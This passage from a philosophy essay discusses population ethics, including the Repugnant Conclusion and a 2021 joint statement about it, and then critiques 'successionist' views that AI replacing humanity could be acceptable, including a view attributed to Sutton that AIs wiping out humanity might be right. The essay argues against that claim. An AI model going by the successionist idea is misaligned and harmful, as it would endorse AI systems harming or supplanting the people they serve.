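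Experts can't satisfy all of their intuitions about populations either. Caviola and colleagues note that there may be no way to keep the strong intuitions behind both the average and the total view. The best-known problem for the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For instance, two trillion people at happiness level 1 have twice as much total happiness as ten billion people at level 100.

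Many philosophers used to think that a theory was refuted if it implied the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other researchers published a joint statement saying that this isn't enough to refute a theory. They didn't claim that the conclusion is true, and they disagreed about which theory is best. Their statement matters for extinction because the total view, which implies the conclusion, gives one of the strongest reasons to prevent extinction if future lives would be good.

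The statement also shows that expertise is most useful for comparing theories. These researchers knew that every theory of population ethics has some implication that seems wrong, so they could weigh those implications against each other. Someone who reads about the Repugnant Conclusion in a survey sees only what is wrong with one theory. Philosophers may therefore be better judges of theories even if their first reactions are no more reliable than anyone else's.

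Lay judgments can still show when philosophers have mistaken their own intuitions for common sense. Many philosophers have found it intuitive that creating happy people is morally neutral, but most of the public doesn't seem to agree. Philosophers can defend that view, but not on the grounds that everyone finds it intuitive.

### Debunking successionist intuitions

Successionist views may have distorting causes too, such as the wish of people who build AI to feel good about their work. In this case, the moral premise is easy to accept, because a belief about humanity's replacement is no more likely to be true if it comforts AI developers. The claim about causes is the weak point, because no study has shown that technologists accept succession for comfort, and some may have been persuaded by arguments.

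Successionists also face Singer's problem of debunking selectively. Some dismiss loyalty to humans as a relic of evolution but call AIs our children. Singer attributes parental love to the genes parents share with their children, and AIs share none of our genes. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to humans, it should also discredit parental feelings for AIs.

But perhaps it discredits neither. Sommers argues that the evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't undermine his love for his daughter. He doesn't have to believe that she matters more than other children from an impartial point of view. Similarly, people can want humanity to survive without claiming that humans are better than any possible successor, and a technologist can be fond of AIs without claiming that they deserve to inherit the world.

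Sutton's view that it could be acceptable for AIs to wipe out humanity goes further, because it is a claim about what would be right for everyone, including the people who would die. Fondness for AI isn't enough to support that claim.
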